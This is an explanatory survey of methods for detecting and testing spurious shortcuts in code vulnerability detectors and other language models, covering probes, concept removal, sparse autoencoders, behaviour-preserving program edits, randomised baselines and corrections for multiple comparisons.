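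The readings still depend on the prompts. When Wilam changed the mixture of lengths, names and surrounding code, the typical profile shifted 2.3 times as much as it did when he generated new prompts from the same mixture. The study covers one model and only Python, and its constructs are parts of the language's grammar and built-in names. An analyst could try the same method on one project's naming style, but would have to specify that style first. Wilam suggests using sparse autoencoders to find candidate concepts and calibrated profiles to test them.

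### Whether single neurons have single meanings

Reading neurons directly makes more sense if most of them have one meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that most do. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B nearly 90% of neuron poles (each pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and about another 7% have two related functions.

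Part of the argument is that earlier researchers mistook unfamiliar concepts for arbitrary mixtures. One neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, and concluded that it detects a pointed contour. Better tools matter too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

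In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence in favour of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. An analyst could then examine a fine-tuned detector's own neurons and avoid the problem of using an autoencoder trained on a different version of the model.

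Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, which matters particularly for bias. Cammarata's estimate allows a neuron with one main function to have small offshoots, so it could include a neuron that responds mainly to writes into a buffer and slightly to the names used in one carelessly written project. As with clusters, a mostly correct label such as "buffer writes" would hide the spurious association.

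## Whether the model uses what it encodes

Clusters, probes, neurons and sparse features can all show that a code model encodes something it should ignore, such as the project a function came from. But experiments on language models show that a model often doesn't rely on an attribute that can be recovered from its hidden states.

### Properties a model had no reason to learn

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. They then trained a probe to recover tense from the model's representations of other sentences. For one type of model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the model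 had learned from the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could have helped. In an artificial task, the researchers inserted the letter `c` at random into half of the letter strings. Its presence was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller models encoded less of this information.

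A vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT starts with whatever CodeBERT learned in pretraining. If its fine-tuning data came from a single project, it could not have learned to use the project to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. Given functions from several projects, a probe might still identify each function's project from the detector's hidden states. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure to recover a property can be more informative than its success, since a model can't use information that its hidden states lack.

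To show that a model uses an attribute, an analyst has to intervene, either by editing the program and comparing the model's outputs or by editing the hidden state and letting the model finish its computation. Editing the program assumes that the edit changes the suspected feature and nothing else that should matter, and that the result still resembles the model's training code. Editing the hidden state assumes that the analyst has found how the model represents the feature, and that the later layers can process the altered state normally.

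### Removing directions from the hidden state

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing it. If a linear probe with weights w predicts the property from a hidden state h, they subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

Once researchers remove the direction a probe uses from the model's internal states, that probe can no longer distinguish the labels, but another might succeed using a different direction. They therefore train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label. If the model's output then gets worse, the model probably used the property that the labels describe.

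They applied the method to BERT's top layer and measured how often the model predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the table, the number of directions removed is out of 768, and all other values are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
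|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name (person, place) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe easily recovered where phrases start, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them a lot, far more than random removal did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal.

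The result for phrases comes only from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's own training, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. The corresponding random removals left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries to predict a hidden word. It may also use them in earlier layers, which removing information at the top layer can't show.

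The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues gave the missing labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This fully restored accuracy for parts of speech but raised it to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken information other than the labels.

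### Damage to other features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that concept removal can mislead even in very favourable conditions. An invented detector whose hidden states consist of two numbers illustrates the problem. The first number is 1 if a bounds check is missing and −1 if it is present, and the second is positive if the function contains the name `buf`. The detector classifies a function as vulnerable when the first number is positive and ignores the second.

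| Function | Hidden state | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Check missing, contains `buf` | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Check present, contains `buf` | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Check missing, no `buf` | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Check present, no `buf` | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe for `buf` could classify all four functions correctly from the second number alone, but two of them would then lie only 1 from its boundary. If it weights both numbers equally, all four lie √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Common training methods favour the wider margin, so the probe will use the first number too, even though the name and the missing check are unrelated across the four functions.

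Removing the probe's direction turns the first number into 0 for two of the functions. The detector has to guess on those two, so its expected accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the detector relied on the name. The removal also doesn't fully eliminate the name, which can still be read from the sign of the second number in the other two functions.

Restoring the name would not expose the mistake, because only one of the two functions at (0, 0) contains `buf`. A retrained output layer could use the name to separate them and reach 100% again.

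Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can pick up task features in this way even when separate features predict the attribute perfectly. In their experiments on text, removing the attribute also removed more of the useful features as the correlation between attribute and task increased, until the classifier was only guessing. When they applied the removal to a classifier that didn't use the attribute, the classifier either began to use it or became less accurate. This is a serious problem for studying names like `buf`, which usually accompany the operations that a detector should examine.

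### Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

Code is unusually well suited to the other kind of test, because a compiler or a simple analysis can check that renaming, reordering or adding dead code leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, whereas someone who rewords an English sentence has to judge whether its meaning has stayed the same. A rename is safe if the new name doesn't clash with another and nothing in the program treats names as text. Two neighbouring statements without outside effects can swap places if neither writes to anything the other reads or writes.

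*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) describes an early method that adapts delta debugging, a technique for finding the smallest input that makes a program fail. The method splits a program into parts, deletes some of them and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. If it does, the method continues with the shorter program, stopping when deleting any single remaining part would change the prediction. If a vulnerable function shrinks to `buf [ ]` and the detector still classifies it as vulnerable, those tokens are enough to produce that prediction. They may not be what determined the prediction for the full function, because the fragment is unlike anything in the training data and the model may treat it differently.

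Risse and Böhme (2024) later applied edits that preserve a program's logic, and also tested whether detectors recognise fixes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that language models overfit to the variants of code in their training data. Removing `filename` from a search trigger, which weakened the trigger, was also a test on the input.

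Das and colleagues organised such tests into a framework that sorts the features of code into genuine and spurious signs of a vulnerability. Their edits either kept a flaw or repaired it. In one example, a program reserves 10 bytes and then copies in ten integers, which usually take 40 bytes. Reserving 9 bytes instead keeps the flaw, and reserving 40 removes it. A detector that tracks the flaw should change its prediction only after the second edit.

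Testing whether a detector responds to a flaw requires both edits that repair the flaw and edits that keep it. The detector SySeVR changed its verdict in 92% of cases when the researchers repaired a double free, a flaw in which a program releases the same memory twice. It also changed its verdict in 36% of cases when they edited the code but kept the flaw. LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, never changed its verdict after either kind of edit, whatever the flaw.

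One test for spurious features replaced identifiers with symbolic names such as `VAR1`. LineVul's precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, fell by 67.7 points, while its recall fell by only 0.4. It still caught almost as many vulnerable functions as before but flagged many more safe ones. Its predictions therefore depend on names, though the unfamiliar placeholders may explain the change more than reliance on any particular name does.

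An edit that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged may still add a feature that the model associates with a particular label. Das and colleagues found a possible reason why adding a condition that never holds lowered the recall of two detectors, DeepWukong and ReVeal. In the training data, 326 files contain fixes that use such conditions, so the detectors may have learned to associate these conditions with repaired code. However, the edit also affected ReVeal on real code from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects, so this pattern in the training data may not fully explain the drop.

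### Plausible explanations

The lines a detector highlights to explain its verdict are weaker evidence of what it uses. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined the lines that four detectors highlighted when they correctly called a function vulnerable. One function was vulnerable because it opened a file without ensuring that the file name couldn't lead to a different file. LineVul classified the function as vulnerable with nearly 100% confidence, but it assigned only 8% of the credit to the line that opens the file and 27% to part of an error message in another branch.

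The researchers call a verdict untrustworthy if the overlap between the highlighted lines E and the truly vulnerable lines G, measured as |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|, is at most 0.5. By this standard, 64% to 93% of the correct verdicts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The threshold is strict, since a detector that highlights three lines, including the only vulnerable one, scores 1/3 and fails.

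Their tool, UntrustVul, identifies such verdicts without knowing where the flaw is. It compares each highlighted line with vulnerable lines from past projects, then checks whether the highlighted lines that don't resemble these affect a line that does. It agreed with the overlap measure far more often than did tests that rename variables or insert function calls. On one dataset its F1 scores were 0.82 to 0.91, compared with at most 0.54 for those tests. But the overlap measure concerns whether an explanation is plausible, so agreeing with it more often doesn't make UntrustVul a better test of what a detector uses. Highlighting a line doesn't establish that the line affected the verdict, since a detector might highlight the vulnerable line and still give the same verdict after someone repairs it.

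### Verdicts and simple code metrics

In September 2025, Weissberg and colleagues published the most direct study of whether vulnerability detectors depend on superficial properties. They trained a classifier solely on 23 metrics computed from a syntax tree, such as the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops and the number of `goto` statements. They compared it with five language models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. The data came from PrimeVul, a set of 224,533 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable, from 755 projects. The test functions were from later changes than the training functions.

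In the table, F1 is a percentage, and the last column shows the share of variation in a model's response to edits that the metrics explain.

| Classifier | F1 | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 20.7 | 0.42 |
| 23 code metrics | 20.3 | |
| PDBERT | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6 | near 0 |
| LineVul | 18.5 | 0.25 |
| StarCoder 2 | 17.1 | near 0 |

Random guessing would score 4.4. GPT-4o scored 5.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.8, but the researchers prompted these two models without fine-tuning them. A classifier that used only the number of local variables achieved over 90% of the F1 score of one that used all 23 metrics.

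Two classifiers with equal scores may use different methods, since they could be right about different functions. The researchers therefore tested four conditions. The first is that the models encode the metrics. Linear probes predicted the size of the syntax tree with an R² of 0.91 on UniXcoder and 0.80 on CodeGen 2.5. The second is that the metrics add nothing new. Giving them to the models as extra inputs changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. The third is that the metrics correlate with the models' verdicts, which they did for all five.

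The fourth condition is causal dependence. For each function, the researchers applied the previous and next changes that its developers had made, then recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy, and in the metrics. A linear regression used the changes in the metrics to produce an estimate Δs of the change in the prediction. The dependence is

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − Δȳ)²,

where Δȳ is the average change. A value of 0.42 for UniXcoder means that the metrics account for 42% of the variance in how its predictions shifted.

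CodeGen 2.5's hidden states reveal the size of the syntax tree, but the model shows no sign of using it in this way. Changes in the metrics explain almost none of the changes in its predictions. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the two larger models rely on other simple features, because they detect vulnerabilities no better than the small ones. The experiment provides no direct evidence that the larger models use such features.

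For the three smaller models, the evidence of causation is weaker than the term suggests. Real changes make the edited code natural, but they alter more than the metrics. A developer who adds a bounds check also adds a condition and several nodes to the syntax tree. If the detector's score then falls, it may be responding to the check. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden variable of this kind could make them overestimate the effect. A stricter test would declare a few local variables that nothing uses, which raises the most predictive metric without affecting safety. (The length control that Melo and colleagues applied to their probes doesn't settle this either, since it tests whether a probe needs length and not whether the model does.)

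The study tested five fine-tuned models with 125 million to about 7 billion parameters and two older general models, all on single functions out of context. General models in 2026 find serious vulnerabilities in real software, so these scores do not describe current ability. The experiments cannot show whether the newer models also react to superficial metrics.

### From a candidate pattern to a verified shortcut

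In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a complete procedure for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and testing whether the models use them. They first applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained to decide how two sentences relate.

GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. Each comes with a line of Python that returns true or false for any example, so nobody has to judge case by case whether the pattern is present. For "negation in the second sentence", the line checks for words such as "not", "no" and "never". Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced the 625 candidates to 172.

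The next step tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in 5,000 examples. It uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ratio must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. It must then pass both tests again in a held-out 30% of the examples. The ten best patterns advance to the following step.

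So far this is only an association in the data. The screening step is to test the model on examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the model predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, it may be relying on the pattern. But those examples may also be difficult for other reasons, so the last step is to edit them.

GPT-4o rewrites an example as little as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The Python line confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer. For each accepted edit, the shift is

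Δp = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example).

Comparing each example with its edited version cancels out most differences between examples. A pattern counts as a verified shortcut if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

Nine of the ten patterns had a verified effect on BERT, and six had one on RoBERTa. For example, removing the overlap in vocabulary between the sentences reduced the probability of "follows" by about 15 points. Three patterns that affected BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same data, so counting associations in that data could not have revealed this difference.

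The pattern that failed on both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.0. It combines words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that models don't necessarily rely on a strong association in the data. But the average shift was −7.4 points, almost the same as the −7.9 for negation, which passed. The test for this pattern used only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation, and had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the models do not use the pattern.

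Imperfect edits could also cause false positives. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits for this task and found that five had slightly changed the correct answer, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the answer, and a model that uses no shortcut responds to those edits with a drop of 60 points, its average shift is −6 points. That wouldn't explain the shift of 15 points, but it is close to some of the smaller shifts.

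### Patterns that belong to the task

The same procedure verified no patterns in BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It found ten strongly associated patterns in each of two datasets, mostly lists of words like "terrible" or "superb". Five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other were common enough to test, and the average shifts were only 0.3 and 0.7 points.

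The test shows that the models don't depend on those particular word lists, but they may still use such words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a negative review was still negative in its new wording, and the models still classified it as negative.

Ravuru and Srivastava also erased the directions for the eight patterns from the hidden states of one of the models, and its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. An analyst who had used only this method might have concluded that the model relied heavily on the listed words. But the erasure probably removed much of the model's representation of sentiment in general, the kind of damage that Kumar and colleagues describe.

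A verified dependence isn't always a bias, either. In models that detect toxic comments, the procedure verified a pattern for mentions of race or ethnicity, which shouldn't count as toxic in themselves. But the pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points on BERT, was the presence of insults like "idiot" and "stupid", which a toxicity detector should rely on.

### The same procedure on code

The invented dataset of 1,000 C functions shows how this might work for a vulnerability detector. The odds of being vulnerable are 160/40 for functions with the name `buf` and 340/460 for functions without it, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4, well above the minimum. For the replication, the analyst should hold back whole projects instead of random functions, because otherwise one carelessly written project could produce the association in both parts of the data.

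The executable pattern should query the syntax tree for a variable called `buf`, because a plain text search would also find the word in comments and error messages.

Suppose that in the screening step, the detector flags 14 of the 40 safe functions that contain `buf` (35%) and 46 of the 460 safe functions that don't (10%). The difference suggests a shortcut, but functions with buffers may be harder to judge. The analyst therefore edits the programs and records the average change in the predicted probability of "vulnerable".

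| Edit | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Rename `buf` to `item` | −9 |
| In the same functions, rename another variable to `item` | −1 |
| In functions without the name, rename an array to `buf` | +7 |
| Repair the flaw and keep the name `buf` | −4 |

If the shifts in the first row have a standard deviation of 30 points over the 200 functions, the standard error is 30/√200 = 2.1. The t-statistic is then −4.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to −5 points. The second row shows that little of the shift comes from renaming itself, and the third shows that adding the name has the opposite effect. The fourth shows that the detector responds less to repairing the flaw than to changing the name, which would be a bias in a security tool.

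A program can make and check the first three edits without a language model. It can rename the variable and confirm that the code still compiles and behaves as before, which avoids the changed answers that weaken the evidence from text. It can also edit one name at a time. The text edits often removed several patterns together, so each shift was an upper limit on what a single pattern contributed.

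Other patterns, such as a function's length, are harder to test because an analyst can't change them alone. A call to `strcpy` may itself be the flaw, and replacing it with an equivalent loop changes the function's length and structure as well as removing the name.

The procedure also requires a person or language model to express the suspected shortcut as a simple rule, so Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. An analysis of hidden states could help here. If a cluster or sparse feature responded mainly to functions from one project, an analyst could look for what those functions share, such as a prefix on their variable names, and then rename the variables to see whether the detector's predictions change.

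## Telling a bias in the model from an artefact of the analysis

An analyst can test a suspicious variable name by renaming it, but the pattern in the hidden states that made the name suspicious may come from the analysis instead of the model. In a famous neuroscience example from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that common methods for studying neural networks also find convincing patterns in networks that have learned nothing. Chance is only one cause of such patterns, and ruling it out may not rule out the others.

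### A skewed sample of code

Suppose an analyst clusters the hidden states of 500 vulnerable functions from an image library and 500 safe functions from a web server. In one cluster, 90% of the tokens come from vulnerable functions, perhaps only because those functions handle images. The analyst can check this by repeating the analysis on a sample in which each project contributes equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. If the share in the corresponding cluster falls to about 50%, the original figure was an artefact of the first sample.

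This check can hide a real shortcut if the model is a detector trained on similarly skewed data, because the detector may have learned to treat image code as vulnerable. In the balanced sample, only half of the cluster's tokens would come from vulnerable functions, but the detector would still flag most of the functions in the cluster. The analyst should therefore compare the cluster with the detector's predictions as well as the true labels.

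A second corpus doesn't help if it has the same skew as the first. For example, a pattern that tracked only the age of the code would appear in any two collections of security fixes.

Even a carefully designed sample can be unbalanced. Wilam tried to use the same surrounding constructs in prompts with a `for` loop and prompts with the word `for` in another role. For eight kinds of statement, including `for` and `with`, at least one surrounding construct was still 19 to 68 percentage points more common in one set than in the other. Correcting the imbalance changed the reading for `for` 2.95 times as much as generating new prompts did, and the reading for `with` 5.50 times as much. New prompts from the same generator would have had the same imbalance, so repeating the analysis on them could not have revealed it.

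### Structure that is already in the tokens

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any pattern it produces must come from its input or its architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated each feature. In many settings, the AUROC of these predictions was about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. It fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

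Random layers scramble a token's vector in the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still learn an easily described feature for a word such as "papers". Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks better by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, while in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. They claim only that good descriptions of features are not enough to show that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one.

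The comparison can be made into a statistical test. The analyst computes a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and the same score for B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomised copies reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons* applies this test to BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. The sentiment test used only 1,000 reviews, and BERT's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have revealed a significant difference.

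Probes can also beat chance on untrained models of code. Wilam trained probes to distinguish a Python construct from the same token in another role, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The median accuracy was 65.3% on the hidden states of an untrained model and 99.8% on those of the earliest trained version he tested. Probes on individual neurons reached 80.2% even in the untrained model. Training clearly added a great deal, but comparing the trained model only with guessing would overstate how much.

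The result of a randomisation test also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons*, probes estimated the location of places from their names. Probes on the trained token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and they still explained about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. The token vectors already contained the learned information. In a code model, pretraining could similarly have put information about a project into the vectors for its unusual names. Randomising only the layers would make this information seem to need no training, whereas randomising the token vectors as well would show that it was learned.

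A pattern that appears equally in trained and untrained networks is not evidence of a learned bias, but the trained model may still be biased. For example, the variable name `buf` would probably be easy to recover from both networks, but training could still have taught the detector's later layers to base predictions on it. Renaming the variable would show whether the prediction depends on the name.

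### Different features from different seeds

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if two separate comparisons matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% were. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

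Features that appear in only one of two autoencoders can still seem meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The nearest feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. An analyst who had run the method only once would have had no reason to doubt the first feature's description.

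In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but their autoencoders were larger and their definition of a match was stricter. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to roughly compensate for how rarely they are active.

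Discarding every feature that fails to reappear could remove the ones an analyst of bias most wants. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, and a spurious association could involve a substring such as the prefix one project gives its variables.

Unstable features from different runs can still span the same space. Suppose one run finds three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The best match for any feature has a cosine similarity of 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs on GPT-2 lay in largely the same region of the hidden states. If several runs produce different features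 for one project's functions, the analyst could therefore test the region those features span instead of any single feature.

Repeated runs also make the analyst less likely to miss a feature. A feature that appears in 30% of runs will probably be absent from any given run, but it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of appearing at least once in ten independent runs.

### Results that depend on the measuring tool

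A repeatable method can still give misleading results. Early studies of neurons often trained a probe for some property, ranked the neurons by their importance to the probe, and judged the ranking by how well the same probe performed using only the top-ranked neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) noted that a high score might reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. They tested two kinds of probe with several rankings in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe performed better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking.

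They also changed the values of the top neurons to see which ones the model used. The simplest ranking, based on the difference between a neuron's average activations for different labels, was best at selecting the neurons the model used, although it did not do especially well when judged by probes. An analyst looking for bias may therefore find that the neurons that best reveal which project a function comes from are not the ones that affect the model's verdict.

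Wilam's calibrated readings need no probe, but he reports an artefact that arises because they measure a neuron's response in units of its ordinary variation. Suppose that during training a neuron's response to loops falls from 4 to 3 while its ordinary variation falls from 2 to 1. The standardised response rises from 2 to 3, although the neuron responds less than before. This happened widely in OpenCoder, where the standardised size of the response grew for 144 of 169 constructs but the raw size shrank for 148. Wilam now measures size in raw units. An analyst who reports that a detector's standardised response to `buf` grew during fine-tuning should check that the raw response grew too.

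### False alarms among many clusters

Suppose an analyst tests 350 clusters for a bias, and 10 of them reflect a real one. The test detects 80% of real biases and wrongly flags 5% of the other clusters. It will find 8 of the 10 real biases and flag 0.05 × 340 = 17 other clusters. Of the 25 findings, 8 (32%) are real, though all 25 are significant at the usual 5% level. If only two clusters reflected a real bias, about 8% of the findings would be real.

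The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a cluster needs a p-value below 0.05/350 = 0.00014. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also excludes most real biases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

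p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m,

where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false findings that the analyst will accept. The clusters with the k smallest p-values then count as findings.

With m = 350 and q = 0.1, the thresholds for the four smallest p-values are 0.00029, 0.00057, 0.00086 and 0.00114. If those p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.004, and no larger p-value meets its threshold, the procedure accepts three clusters. The table below shows roughly what each approach would yield on average in this example, assuming the test statistic follows a bell curve.

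| Approach | Real biases found, of 10 | False findings | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for each cluster | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.6 | 0.05 | 97% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 3.1 | 0.3 | 90% |
| False discovery rate of 10%, twice as many programs | 8.3 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5% threshold, then a retest of the 25 findings | 6.4 | 0.9 | 88% |

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes most false alarms, but with the same data it also misses more than half of the real biases that the uncorrected test found. Doubling the number of programs would recover them. Retesting the 25 findings on new programs does nearly as well and requires repeating only 25 tests instead of 350.

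None of this helps against false alarms with other causes. A cluster that reflects only a skewed sample can have a p-value of one in a million and would pass a retest on more functions from the same sources.

The number of false positives grows with the number of features tested. Of 32,000 features with no connection to a label, about 1,600 would pass by chance at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that false positives will dominate such analyses and applies a method called Model-X knockoffs. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. A feature counts as a finding only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. This also guards against selecting a feature merely because it is often active alongside one that matters.

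An autoencoder with many features can also contain a good match for a concept it hasn't learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions of an autoencoder's 73,728 features at random and trained only the other parts. They then looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept, in tasks that included identifying a programming language. In one comparison the average accuracy was 0.70, the same as for a fully trained autoencoder. It would be a mistake to treat such a feature as a unit of the model, but testing on new programs probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the hidden states do encode the language and the selected feature does respond to it.

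The random directions did less well on other measures. In one design, they reproduced 58% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues get results much closer to full training when they let the directions move during training but keep each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. That version scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit its features, compared with 0.90 for full training. But it isn't really random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets up to 36% of a direction's squared length come from training.

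### Stories about word lists

A person or language model asked to name a cluster will usually come up with a name. Heap and colleagues give examples from networks with random weights. One feature was active on the token "Stark" in the names of a university town, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. The language model that labelled it described it as covering nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another feature responded to "Christian", mostly in the name "Hans Christian Andersen", and its description mentioned religion and technology.

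An analyst can measure how often a labeller finds a common role in unrelated tokens by mixing the real clusters with fake ones, made by shuffling tokens between clusters of similar size. The labeller sees both kinds in random order and may answer that the tokens have nothing in common. Suppose the labeller finds a common role in 80% of the real clusters and 45% of the fake ones. If the labeller always recognises a common role when there is one, and wrongly finds one in 45% of the real clusters that lack one, then the proportion of real clusters with a common role is (0.80 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 64%.

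The labeller also shouldn't know how the cluster relates to the model's output, for the same reason that Sharma and colleagues' explainer shouldn't have known the programming language. A labeller who knows that the detector usually flags functions containing the names `tmp`, `size` and `ptr` may call the cluster of those names "unsafe memory handling" instead of "temporary values".

Besides testing a labeller, shuffling can test a proposed interpretation. Wilam grouped Python constructs by how many of their neurons they shared, then checked whether the groups matched various categories better than they matched 1,000 random shuffles of the category labels. The groups matched some categories, such as exceptions and warnings, much better than chance, but not the grammatical distinction between statements and expressions. Because that distinction is fundamental to Python, someone who inspected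 the groups without this test might easily have thought they reflected it.

### Biases that an analysis misses

Precautions against false alarms make real biases easier to miss. In the example with 350 clusters, the 5% threshold misses two of the ten biases, while controlling the false discovery rate on the same data misses about seven. For code, it makes sense to start with a lenient threshold and follow it with a strict test, because a false alarm about a variable name can be ruled out with one renaming experiment, while a missed bias may stay in a security tool for years.

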